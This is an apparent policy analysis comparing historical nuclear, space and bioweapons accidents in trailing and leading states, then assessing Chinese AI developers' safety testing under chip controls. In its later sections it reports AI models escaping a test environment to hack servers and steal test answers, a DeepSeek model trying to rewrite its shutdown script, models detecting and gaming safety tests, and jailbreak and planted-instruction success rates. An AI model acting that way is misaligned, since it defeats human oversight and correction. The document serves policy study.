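On December 2, 1949, on Air Force orders, operators at Hanford switched off filters and processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, releasing thousands of curies of radioactive iodine over the surrounding towns. This secret experiment, the Green Run, imitated Soviet practice, probably to test ways of detecting it from a distance. According to *Plutonium Production*, on the educational site In Time and Place, Hanford normally cooled fuel for 90 to 100 days, and the Soviets used the shorter time to get more plutonium. If that is right,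 the Soviets were processing fuel that was far more radioactive in order to produce plutonium faster.

### Bikini and Windscale

A leader also makes mistakes because it has nobody ahead of it to learn from. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the US exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected 5 or 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would react. Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, about 100 miles away, where more than 60 people received roughly as much radiation as the worst-affected villagers on the Techa. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. Other countries learned from Bravo how far fallout could travel.

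Britain was a trailing state too, and a democracy. In 1957 it was hurrying to develop a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop it, and to persuade the US to share nuclear secrets again. It pushed two reactors at Windscale, in northwest England, to produce tritium for the bomb, a use their designers had not planned for. On October 10, less than two weeks after the Kyshtym explosion, staff found one of the reactors on fire. By later estimates, the escaped radiation caused up to about 240 cancers.

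Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report of the Windscale inquiry secret, partly to protect the agreement he hoped to reach with the United States. Windscale is one of the clearest cases of a state cutting corners to catch up, and Britain had an elected government.

### Missiles and spacecraft

The deadliest Soviet rocket accident involved the R-16 missile. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* describes the R-16 as an answer to the American Atlas, which could carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The R-16's designers planned its first launch for July 1961, but Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, decided to launch it before November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

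RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what followed. On October 23, the fueled missile began to leak and several of its components failed. The head of the test range later said his team had proposed draining the fuel, but the managers refused. They had no procedure for this, and the corrosive fuel would have made the missile unusable for another attempt. The next day, technicians made repairs and ran several tests at once on the fully fueled missile while Nedelin sat on a chair less than 20 meters away. Witnesses said the Kremlin called at least twice to ask when the missile would fly.

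About half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switch and ignited the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank below. Official documents list 92 dead, including Nedelin, and other counts range from 78 to 126. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and Soviet readers did not learn the truth until 1989.

Haste clearly contributed to the accident, but the date had more to do with an anniversary than with anything the Americans were about to do. Still, NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* mentions pressure to show that the Soviet Union had working intercontinental missiles, of which it had very few. The United States, which was ahead, had no missile accident as deadly at the same stage. Its worst came in August 1965, when a fire in a Titan II silo in Arkansas killed 53 workers who were modifying the silo.

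Crewed spaceflight allows a better comparison, because the same Soviet program was first ahead and then behind. In early 1961, while racing to put the first person in orbit, its managers required two successful automated flights of the final spacecraft before letting Yuri Gagarin fly. By spring 1967, no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, and NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions in that time.

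The new Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, had failed all three of its automated tests. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* recounts that one spacecraft was lost on reentry, one launch ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad, and the third spacecraft sank in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. The managers still put a cosmonaut on the next flight. Vladimir Komarov took off on April 23, 1967, and died the next day when the parachutes failed.

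The history attributes the decision mainly to the apparently huge American lead and, in its conclusion, also to two approaching anniversaries and a system that discouraged dissent. At least three officials objected at different stages, but majorities overruled them. None of the three had thought of the parachutes, but another automated test might well have exposed the fault, which appeared only when an intact capsule descended normally. None of the earlier capsules had done so.

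Soyuz 1 is probably the best evidence from any of these programs that falling behind made a state less careful, but the Soviet program had also changed in other ways. Sergei Korolev, who had led it through its early successes, died in 1966, and his successor, Vasilii Mishin, was a weaker manager with a more complicated spacecraft. Mishin later denied that pressure from above had caused any errors. Korolev had also taken a risk while he was ahead, when he sent up a crew for the first spacewalk in 1965 without a fully successful test flight beforehand.

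The United States, which was leading the race, had lost three astronauts a few months before Komarov died. On January 27, 1967, fire broke out in an Apollo capsule filled with pure oxygen during a rehearsal on the ground, and opening the hatches took about five minutes. A Senate committee, quoted in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, found that neither NASA nor its contractor had recognized the test as hazardous. It blamed "overconfidence and complacency" after years of using pure oxygen safely. Soviet investigators had similarly found that the R-16's managers trusted the missile too much, although the investigators would have had good reason not to mention the calls from the Kremlin.

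In March 1967, less than seven weeks before the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died, Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training cosmonauts, said that unnecessary haste had caused the Apollo deaths and that the Soviets were not in such a hurry.

In late 1968 it was the leader that took the larger risk, as the models of close races would predict, while the trailing state waited. NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on Apollo 8, the first crewed flight of its Saturn V rocket, partly because of intelligence reports that the Soviets might get there first. The Soviets had a spacecraft for the same trip, called Zond. After it lost cabin pressure and crashed in a November test, they kept their cosmonauts on the ground, and the Americans went first.

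The Soviet Union and the United States each lost two crews in flight. Both American losses were on the space shuttle, in 1986 and 2003, long after the race to the Moon had ended.

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) compares the AI race to the nuclear and space races, and argues that even near-equal capabilities would be dangerous because China is unwilling to cooperate. It recommends that the US extend its lead as far as possible. Apollo 8 gives that view some support, but the Soviets launched Soyuz 1 after the American lead had grown.

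### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, a city of more than a million people. At least 66 people died, most of whom lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. Many more could have died if the wind had been blowing toward the city center. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the Soviet bioweapons program who moved to the US that year, said workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

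By 1979 the US had no comparable program. Richard Nixon ended American work on biological weapons in 1969, and an international ban took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then greatly expanded its own program in secret. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after touring abandoned American sites in December 1991. American deception may have encouraged that assumption. In the 1960s the US used double agents to feed Moscow false reports about chemical weapons, and the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that it had done the same with biological weapons.

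The Soviets were somewhat behind in biology. Stalin's support for the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko had crippled Soviet genetics, and in the early 1970s leading scientists used the promise of new weapons to win money for modern research. But nothing in Alibek's account of the missing filter suggests that a race caused the leak. The US program also had accidents, including three fatal infections among its workers between 1951 and 1964, but it never caused an epidemic in a city. The main difference at Sverdlovsk was that a military plant secretly handled tons of anthrax amid a large population.

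### China's record when it was behind

China tested its first nuclear weapon on October 16, 1964, about 19 years after the US and 15 after the Soviet Union. It promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986, when China had around 200. China did not deploy missiles that could reach all of the US until the early 1980s, and it deployed only a handful then.

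China kept its nuclear arsenal small for more than half a century, which is the strongest case against the idea that trailing states always race. This fits the prediction that a state far behind will wait, but Chinese leaders also had another reason. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping thought that a few weapons able to survive an attack would deter anyone, so matching the superpowers would gain China little. That view was also convenient for a poor country. Since about 2020 a richer China has been building up quickly, to roughly 600 warheads by 2025, while relations with the US have worsened.

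A state with a small arsenal can still run an unsafe program. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead several hundred miles over its own territory, which the Soviet Union had done in 1956 but the US never did. China also tested bombs in the open air until 1980, although the US and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1963 to stop. By 1963 each superpower had already carried out around 200 such tests, while China carried out 22 in total. Because China was behind, it had a reason to accept fallout from tests that the two leading states no longer needed.

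China's worst experience with haste was an economic campaign, not a weapons program. In 1957 Mao announced that the country would overtake Britain in steel within 15 years, and the following year the Great Leap Forward sent millions of peasants to make steel in backyard furnaces while crops rotted in the fields. Local officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist, and the government took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved. Mao had set the steel target himself, though Britain posed no military threat that China had to match, and few officials dared tell him the plan was failing.

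In nuclear power, by contrast, the trailing state reacted more cautiously to an accident than the leader did. On March 16, 2011, five days after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, China's State Council stopped approving new reactors and ordered inspections of existing ones. China had 13 operating reactors, compared with 104 in the US, and the most ambitious building program in the world. It didn't resume approvals until October 2012, and then only for a few coastal plants that met stricter standards. The US also ordered safety improvements but kept licensing reactors, approving two new ones in Georgia in February 2012.

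So after Fukushima the trailing country was the more cautious one. But China let work continue on most of the reactors it had already started, and no rival stood to gain much from the delay. An AI accident might also be harder to see than Fukushima, which was on television across China and led frightened shoppers to empty stores of salt in the belief that it would protect them.

China's space program has put villagers at risk through carelessness, but it has been cautious with its astronauts. It flew its Shenzhou spacecraft four times without a crew before Yang Liwei's flight in October 2003, 42 years after Gagarin's. It has never lost an astronaut in flight. In November 2025, after finding a cracked window in a docked Shenzhou, it brought the crew home in a different one and sent up an uncrewed replacement. The government had not announced a deadline for beating the US at anything in orbit.

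China's rockets have a worse record. A Long March rocket exploded in January 1995, and its debris killed six people. In February 1996, the first Long March 3B veered off course seconds after liftoff and crashed beside a village near the Xichang launch center. The government reported six deaths, but foreign witnesses suspected the number was much higher.

China built its main launch centers far inland during the Cold War, partly to protect them from attack. Its rockets therefore flew over towns and farms, and dropped stages containing toxic fuel have continued to land near villages. The United States, which was ahead, launched mostly over the ocean. The difference was due more to China's military fears than to haste.

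China's launchers became much more reliable after 1996. Foreign insurers and customers had insisted on finding out what caused earlier failures, and American satellite companies took part in the reviews. The US government later penalized those companies for passing on knowledge that could also improve Chinese missiles, and Congress tightened export rules so much that American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets. The same problem could arise with AI, since methods for making a system more reliable often also make it more useful.

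China's private launch companies have added a new kind of risk. In June 2024 a rocket stage from Space Pioneer, a company trying to match SpaceX's Falcon 9, broke loose during a ground test in Henan province, took off and crashed into a hillside near a city. Nobody was reported hurt. The accident is closer to what people fear from trailing AI companies than anything in the state's crewed space program.

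### Racing because of a false belief

States have also raced because they wrongly thought they were behind. In the late 1950s, many American officials and analysts believed that the Soviet Union had far more intercontinental missiles than the US. Khrushchev encouraged this mistake by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. The Army and Navy doubted this "missile gap", but others sidelined their objections. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American ones. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, lost Nedelin and his staff to a rushed test in the same period.

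Many of the scientists who urged the US to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. But Germany decided in June 1942 not to attempt a crash program, because it concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The Bulletin doesn't blame the scientists, who had little information, but argues that better intelligence might have made the Manhattan Project unnecessary.

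The United States continued both the atomic bomb and missile races after learning that it was not behind. American investigators in Europe had found by the end of 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but Hanford kept producing plutonium and had its largest releases of radioactive iodine the following year. The Kennedy administration learned in 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, but went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Once a government has built factories and made promises, it has reasons to continue besides the fear of being behind.

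Leaders' beliefs about the gap therefore matter at least as much as its actual size in predicting what a trailing state will do. The Bulletin quotes a warning from the engineer Missy Cummings that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake, so a rival could spend heavily trying to match something that doesn't exist. The Soviet biologists made a different mistake, imagining a hidden American program because the Americans could run one and, in Soviet eyes, had every reason to lie about it. Chinese officials could easily think the same way about the models that American companies keep to themselves.

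### Weighing the explanations

The table sets out which of the possible causes were present in the main cases.

| Program | Behind at the time | Secret | For weapons | Autocracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1944–57 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Large releases of iodine |
| Mayak, 1948–57 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High doses to workers and villagers |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | No | Yes | Yes | No | High doses on Rongelap, one fisherman dead |
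| Windscale, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Up to about 240 cancers |
| R-16 missile, 1960 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 92 dead |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | No | No | No | No | 3 dead |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 dead |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No, but officials thought so | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 66 dead |
| Chinese crewed flights since 1999 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No deaths in flight |

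Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. There seems to be no systematic study comparing accident rates in leading and trailing states across technologies. Political scientists have done a good deal of statistical work on arms races, but mainly to find out whether they lead to war. A proper comparison of accident rates would have to include programs that caught up with and without accidents, measure accidents per reactor or per launch, and allow for accidents that secretive governments never admitted. The cases can show that an explanation is possible or has exceptions, but not how much each cause matters on average.

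Almost every case of serious harm involved secrecy, on both sides. Hanford's neighbors didn't learn the scale of its early releases until 1986, so they could not object. The Apollo 1 fire happened in an open civilian program, and about a year later a Senate committee published what had gone wrong. The Soviet commission on Soyuz 1 took until the autumn of 1968 to finish its report, and the public had to wait decades for the details.

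Military purposes and secrecy are hard to separate because governments usually hide weapons programs. Democracies had safety failures too, at Windscale and Hanford, but autocracy made some accidents worse. At the R-16 launch pad, for example, nobody could make a marshal obey the safety rules.

Poverty mattered too. The Soviet Union was still recovering from a devastating war when it built Mayak, and Brown says the plant had a shoestring budget. In China, by contrast, poverty probably helped keep the nuclear arsenal small.

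Being behind clearly contributed to the disasters at Mayak, Windscale and Soyuz 1, and probably to the R-16 disaster. But the US did a lot of damage while it was ahead, and China stayed behind in several technologies for decades without rushing. Drexel and Withers claim that nations slightly behind take the greatest risks. That fits Soyuz 1 better than Mayak, whose worst years came when the Soviet Union had hardly any bombs and the US had hundreds.

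Deadlines explain the pattern better than how far behind a state was. The Soviet R-16 missile had to fly before November 7, and Britain wanted its hydrogen bomb before a test ban. Mao set a date for overtaking Britain, and even the United States, the leader, ran Apollo to meet John F. Kennedy's promise of a landing by 1970. China had no comparable deadline for its small nuclear arsenal or its slow crewed space program. A trailing state seems most dangerous when its top leader wants a result by a particular date and the people who know about the problems can't refuse.

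### What AI in China shares with these programs

Some of these conditions exist in Chinese AI. China is behind, its relations with the leading state are hostile, and officials who deliver bad news can suffer for it. Its developers are short of chips, and testing uses chips, so they face a choice between production and safety similar to the one Mayak's managers faced. However, the government's deadlines are for spreading AI through the economy. If the historical pattern holds, Chinese officials are more likely to cut corners in spreading AI than in building the most capable model.

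China today differs from the Soviet Union of 1949 in other ways. It is much richer, and private companies build its best-known models. Many of these companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can look for dangers, which they could not do at Mayak. Foreign customers and investors can also withdraw, much as the satellite insurers did in 1996. But publishing weights also carries a risk, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public.

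China's AI effort would resemble Mayak or the R-16 much more closely if the party-state took over the best laboratories, moved their work into secret military facilities and promised Xi Jinping a result by a certain date. None of that is publicly known to have happened by December 2026. Chinese leaders would be more likely to attempt it if they believed that an American laboratory was hiding a decisive advance, even if that belief was wrong.

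## What Chinese developers have done while short of compute

As far as is publicly known, China's best AI laboratories are still companies that sell or give away their models, so outsiders can examine much of what they do. They have worked under American chip controls since October 2022. Their record is the most direct evidence available on whether Chinese developers cut corners because they are behind, though it concerns companies, not the party-state.

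### What each position predicts

If being behind causes haste, Chinese developers should have tested less and released models with weaker safeguards as the gap with the US grew, and the developers with the fewest chips should have been the least careful. If a wide gap encourages patience, as the fast-following argument and some race models imply, their safety practices should have held steady or improved. The gap may also matter little, because safety practices could depend mainly on what regulators demand and how dangerous the AI models have become.

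A poor safety record alone would not show which of these is right. A developer in a hurry skips tests, but so does a patient one that expects American companies to find the dangers first, as Martin Chorzempa said of some Chinese laboratories. Changes over time and differences between developers are better evidence of the cause.

### How much testing they publish

According to a count that Anthropic cites, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

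A larger count from SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, appeared in October 2026. It covered 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis matched published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by the day of release, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

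The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because they released about 95 models each, and many of those would have been smaller or specialized versions of the same system. A company that tested its best model thoroughly but published nothing about the variants would score badly. Showing that American companies do better would require counting their minor releases in the same way. But nine companies must have released far more than nine flagship models in almost six years, so variants can't explain why so few results were ready on time.

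Companies could also have tested their models privately, as China Economic Review notes, and some testing did happen out of public view. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a newsletter post, reports that CAICT rated nine of them medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". CAICT doesn't name the models in most of its reported results, so a developer may know that its model did badly without its customers finding out.

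Private testing is better than none, but outsiders can't check how thorough it was or whether a bad result delayed a release. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how much Chinese developers test, though they are good evidence that these developers disclose little.

### What independent tests found

Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. The best-known result is still CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models.

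*Red Lines*, a CNAS report (Remler 2026), also cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. An attacker might hide such instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent's owner would be the victim. This weakness is different from helping a malicious user.

There is less evidence about Moonshot's models. Anthropic mentions an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. The cyberattack results that the British and American institutes published for the later K3, described earlier, measured the model's capabilities rather than how often it refused.

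DeepSeek's own technical papers show that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. DeepSeek wrote that a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem. These figures help answer the objection that most of the other testers are American and have an interest in the result.

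In its own test in late 2025, the China Media Project got instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives from both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, using a role-playing trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single such prompt. The DeepSeek tests were run on the company's own website, where the risk control system was presumably switched on. The researchers made only a handful of attempts with one trick, so there is no rate to compare with CAISI's, but the results do suggest that the weakness was not limited to downloaded copies.

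Companies outside China have also received poor safety grades. Axios reported that DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral all failed the July 2026 AI Safety Index. DeepSeek ranked eighth of nine, ahead of Mistral. Alibaba avoided a failing grade even though, like DeepSeek, it didn't answer the index's questionnaire. All three companies that failed were trailing, which fits the claim that trailing companies cut more corners, but Alibaba and Meta were also trailing and did not fail.

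The leading companies have had serious failures too. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that in the month of K3's release, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still cause such an accident, and the most capable models can cause the worst ones. Refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of overall danger, though DeepSeek's weak refusals are still a problem.

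Test results may also become harder to trust. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a likely test, a higher score might not mean it has become safer.

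### Why a shortage of chips favors open weights

The clearest link between scarce compute and weak safeguards comes from how Chinese developers distribute their models, and may have little to do with desperation.

A developer needs chips both to train a model and to run it for customers. If it has too few for both, it can publish the weights and let others run the model on their own chips. In February 2025, weeks after its R1 model made it famous, DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from outside programmers because it was short of servers. Cloud companies that had downloaded R1 kept selling access to it.

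Publishing weights also helps a trailing developer find users who would not pay for the second-best model or send their data to a Chinese server. Chatham House cites an estimate from the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how open weights became prominent in China after the American chip controls of October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT that November. But the chip shortage can't be the whole explanation. Meta published weights too, though it had plenty of chips, and Beijing had already made open source part of its technology strategy in the five-year plan that began in 2021. The government has its own reasons to favor open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that they let factories, logistics networks and robot makers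 adopt AI cheaply, which produces data from the physical world.

Releasing a model's weights weakens safeguards, whatever the motive. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen conversations, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with copies that people have downloaded, and anyone with some skill can train those copies to stop refusing harmful requests.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails on and 40% of the time with them off. People who download a model don't get those guardrails and have to build their own if they want any.

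Some Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that Alibaba has not opened the more powerful version of its latest flagship. In late 2025 the China Media Project had argued that Beijing's commitment to open source ruled out a reversal. Alibaba's decision is only a partial retreat from open source, but companies evidently have more freedom to close their models than that argument implied.

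Money is an obvious reason to close a model. Anthropic observed in May that investors had begun to worry about how Chinese AI companies would earn a return, and a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, is also better able than DeepSeek or Moonshot to supply the chips for hosting its own models. Closing a model for commercial reasons still lets the company monitor and withdraw it, though it also prevents outsiders from inspecting it.

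If this account is right, tighter controls could push the poorer developers toward open weights even if they don't become more reckless. The controls would presumably also make the published models less capable, and it is unclear which effect would matter more for safety.

### Promises and frameworks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a safety pledge organized by the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. They promised to have teams attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect data, and to be more open about safety. SemiAnalysis found test results for only 31 models up to September 2026, so most releases after the pledge almost certainly came without any. The signatories may have tested their models as promised, but there is little evidence that they became more open about safety.

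The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the lab wrote with Concordia and first published in July 2025, is more specific and sets two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and large-scale manipulation. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while one that crosses a red line is too dangerous to deploy.

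The laboratory then tested about 20 Chinese and Western models against these lines, and none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, found the results similar to those of Western laboratories. So China has people who can run demanding safety tests, and its developers have a method available. But the laboratory has no power over DeepSeek or Moonshot, and for more than a year its framework had little visible effect on what they released.

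### Whether practice worsened as the gap changed

We can compare almost nothing from before the chip controls with what Chinese developers have done since, because the controls came a month before ChatGPT, when hardly any Chinese company had released a chatbot of that kind. The SemiAnalysis count goes back to 2021, but the reported totals aren't broken down by year.

The period since then is more useful. The table sets the main events affecting the gap beside what is known about safety.

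| Period | The gap with the US | Safety practice in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to 2023 | US restricts chip sales, then tightens the rules | An early Chinese safety benchmark, September 2023 |
| 2024 | US tightens controls again in December | CAICT releases its first safety tests in April; 17 companies sign the pledge in December |
| 2025 | Models trail by several months | R1-0528 does badly in CAISI's tests; Shanghai framework appears |
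| January to July 2026 | Lag of about eight months in May; K3 narrows it in July | Kimi K2.5 fails to refuse weapons requests far more often than American models; DeepSeek fails the Safety Index |
| September to December 2026 | US acts against distillation and foreign rentals | Several companies publish tests or hold back abilities |

The 2023 benchmark came from SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks language models, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, which checked whether such projects had lasted. CAICT was still launching new tests in 2026.

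The table shows no sign that Chinese developers' practices got worse as the controls tightened. Developers published very little at the start and somewhat more by the end. The Future of Life Institute noted in December 2025 that Z.ai had shared more about how it assessed risks than for the previous edition. Most of the careful steps date from the autumn of 2026, when American chips and models were becoming harder to get.

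This counts against the simplest version of the inference, but not heavily. Anthropic thinks the compute gap has been widening, while the capability lag has averaged about seven months since 2023. In June 2026 the former White House AI czar David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), which is close to that average. If developers hurry because their models are behind, rather than because they have less compute, their reason to hurry has hardly changed.

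The models also became more dangerous over the same period. A developer has more reason to test a model that can break into a company network than one that can't, so testing should have improved somewhat even if competition was making everyone less careful than they would otherwise have been. The restrictions of November 2026 came too late to affect the models in the table, because companies had already trained them.

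The controls may not have caused the distress that leads to gambling. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a field report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes the shortage of compute as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Developers still want more advanced chips, but they have reorganized around having too few. One result is that their engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese chips that they can't spend on safety, so a shortage could reduce care without anyone deciding to take a risk. Whether it has done so is unknown.

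### Whether the developers with the fewest chips behave worst

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance own large data centers and can pay for more. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have much less computing power. Z.ai has been especially constrained since January 2025, when the US Commerce Department put it on a blacklist that bars American companies from selling it controlled technology without a license. If scarcity caused corner-cutting, these three should have clearly worse records than the larger companies.

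| Developer | Access to chips | Signs of weak practice | Signs of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Better | Qwen3-Max fell for an old jailbreak | Keeps its strongest new model closed |
| Tencent | Better | Little public evidence | Long safety document with outside tests |
| ByteDance | Better | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |
| DeepSeek | Worse | 94% compliance under a jailbreak; failing index grade | Outside test for loss of control; new release policy |
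| Moonshot | Worse | Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse weapons requests far more often than American models | Reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | Worse, and blacklisted | Failing index grade in July 2025 | More disclosure; staged release of weights |

The larger companies come out slightly ahead, mostly because DeepSeek did poorly, but the ranking isn't stable. Alibaba came last of eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, just behind DeepSeek, although it had plenty of chips then too.

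Z.ai is the most useful case, since the US cut it off more completely than its competitors. The institute gave it an F in July 2025, six months after the blacklisting, and a D that December. Its grade rose in the year it lost legal access to advanced American chips. But Z.ai was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave it a reason to look responsible, so the blacklist may not have affected the grade.

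Company size also makes the comparison harder. Tencent and Alibaba are large listed companies with compliance departments and many foreign customers, while DeepSeek has a small staff. If Tencent tests more, that could be because it has more people to do it.

Much of the evidence needed to settle this is missing. Outsiders can only estimate how many chips each company uses, and they know even less about how long it spends on safety tests. The December 2025 index left out ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot. CAICT's results could help if it named the models. Remler found that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, and CAISI has since published another, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes Neo Research, the group behind the findings on test awareness, as one of the few independent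 laboratories that test Chinese models systematically.

### What the state required

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers commended several Chinese safety practices, such as labeling AI content and reporting incidents, but Chinese regulations called for these. The government has continued to focus on the kinds of harm those regulations address. The Next Web reports that a campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026 mainly targeted deepfakes, fraud and disinformation. In July the authorities started building a safety benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

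No published rule required Moonshot to reduce its model's cyber abilities or Tencent to bring in outside testers, but both companies may have been responding to officials. Xi Jinping warned about AI twice in July, the new safety framework followed in September, and Thorbecke reports that officials have announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI. Companies that expect a law have good reason to prepare for it, and Chinese executives sometimes act before they receive a written order.

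Also, nobody has shown that a ministry told DeepSeek to release a model that was easy to jailbreak. The state checked the model's politics but didn't stop the other failures. This is evidence that the government paid little attention to these dangers while it was behind, not that Chinese leaders decided to accept the risk in order to catch up.

### Safety as a point of competition

In November 2026 Chinese developers began to advertise their caution. When Tencent (2026) launched its Hy4 model, it promised to publish system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and risks) along with the weights, and described this as part of its commitment to responsible open-source development. The resulting document is 81 pages long. Thorbecke writes that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks.

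Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4, to make the model less useful for cyberattacks (Chang, 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*). Limiting training data suits open-weight models better than refusals do, because users can't extract knowledge that the model never learned. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained without text on biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to teach them that material.

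Holding back abilities is better evidence of care than publishing a document, because the skills that help a model attack a network also help it find and fix bugs, which customers will pay for. Moonshot gave up some of those skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it has few chips and its investors want it to catch up with the Americans. Z.ai carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.

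DeepSeek, which had done worst in the tests, commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. This was probably the Concordia evaluation that found the attempts to rewrite the shutdown script. On December 3, DeepSeek published a risk policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four dangers it covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will now approve the release of weights separately from the launch of an online service. Before publishing any model, it will test the model without the guardrails that protect the service.

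Under DeepSeek's risk management policy, how much review a model needs depends on how it compares with other companies' models in each area of danger. The tiers below follow Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Tier | Ability in the area of danger | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the best closed ones | Analysis against red lines, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
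| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | The committee's approval, and evidence of an adequate margin before any red line |

L1 is based on the idea that a model adds little danger if people can already download a more capable one. But if Moonshot publishes a stronger model next month, a DeepSeek model that would have needed the committee's approval no longer does. The least careful publisher of open weights could in effect set the threshold for everyone who adopts a policy like this. Falling behind would also reduce the scrutiny that DeepSeek's models receive, even if nobody at the company decided to hurry.

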